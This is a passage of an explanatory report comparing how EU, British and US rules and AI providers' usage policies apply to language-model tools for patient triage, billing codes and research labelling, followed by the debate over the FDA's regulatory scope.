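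The triage tool would probably be in class IIa or above, though its exact class is less clear. A missed heart attack can kill, which suggests class III, but the EU's official guidance generally puts software that helps triage critically ill patients in class IIb. The same guidance excludes billing software and software that only analyses populations, so the coding and forum tools would normally fall outside the regulation. The research group still needs a legal basis to process posts about people's health, because they are sensitive personal data.

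The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it, with automation bias in mind. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to two later dates.

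The first date, 2 December 2027, applies to systems whose use is listed in the Act's Annex III, such as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The second, 2 August 2028, applies to AI that is, or is part of, a product already covered by EU safety law, if that law requires an outside assessment. This group includes medical devices in class IIa and above.

A triage tool could belong to both groups. The list plainly includes software that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department. A tool that sorts a clinic's inbox is a less clear case, because the inbox is not an emergency service but the tool's most important job is to find emergencies in it. Its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The billing tool belongs to neither group, and the forum tool may be exempt because the Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

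A clinic can also take on a developer's duties. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on its provider's obligations. A clinic that writes its own triage prompt for a general chatbot could therefore have far more legal duties than one that buys a certified tool.

These rules may become less strict. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would put more software in lower device classes and exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements.

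### The United Kingdom's older device rules

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The MHRA said in 2023 that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one.

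The triage tool would therefore probably be a device in Great Britain too. But the 2002 rules put much stand-alone software in class I, the lowest, for which the manufacturer declares compliance without an outside assessment. The same tool could need a notified body's certificate in Northern Ireland but only the manufacturer's declaration in Great Britain. In 2022 the government announced plans to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

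England also has safety standards for health IT, which require suppliers and NHS organisations to identify hazards and keep records of how they control them. The standards cover software used in patients' care even if it is not a medical device. They might not apply to a coding tool used only for payment, but the case for applying them is stronger if clinicians rely on a tool's codes.

The table gives the most likely answers. Each could change with the maker's claims or an added function.

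| Tool | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks forum posts for research | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Ranks patients' messages by urgency | Device if meant to find emergencies; unclear for routine complaints | Device, class IIa or above, and high-risk under the AI Act | Device, possibly class I |
| Assigns billing codes | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |

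### What model providers forbid

Suppliers of language models set their own limits on medical use. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and prohibit automated high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reaches consumers, but exempts tools that businesses provide to other businesses. Google's 2025 terms for developers using its Gemini models were stricter, barring use in clinical practice and any use that needs approval from a medical device regulator.

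A triage tool whose labels go to a nurse could therefore comply with the first two policies but break the third. Google also offers MedGemma, an open model for health developers. Its model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits, says that its outputs should not directly inform diagnosis or treatment and that developers must validate the model for their own use.

These restrictions are mostly matters of contract. A supplier can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but a patient is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. A model card's restrictions have less force unless the licence includes them, and the supplier of a downloadable model may never find out how people use it. Complying with a usage policy does not make a device lawful either. The restrictions matter more as evidence of purpose, because they help the supplier argue that it did not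 offer the general model for medical use. The company that built the triage tool is then responsible for it.

Health care providers object to bearing that responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Makers have information about the model that a clinic lacks, but only the clinic can see how its patients write and whether its nurses follow the labels.

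### The dispute over scope

The FDA's paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*. Those who want broader rules worry that influential tools escape testing. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, said that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience they do not always do so. The patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

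Business groups worry more about delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that rules that are too strict or too loose could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. It supports the two risk scales but wants the framework to keep out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. But some developers want the FDA to lead. Sharif Vakili, whose company UpDoc uses AI to follow up with patients between visits, warned that without FDA leadership, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors and a backlash against them.

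The health studies give some support to both worries. ChatGPT Health underrated some emergencies, which is a reason for testing, but the drop in recorded errors at Penda suggests that a long wait for authorisation could also do harm. Much depends on what a tool replaces. A slightly unreliable ranking may help patients at a clinic that leaves messages unread overnight, but endanger them at one where a nurse already reads each message within the hour.

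Allowing early use while collecting data, as TEMPO does, could reduce the conflict. But without a suitable comparison, the data won't show whether a tool helps. The programme also does nothing about companies that avoid medical claims. A supplier that calls its product "inbox management" may face no device review, while a competitor that promises to find emergencies has to produce evidence. The nurse could be using the same model in both cases and relying on it equally.
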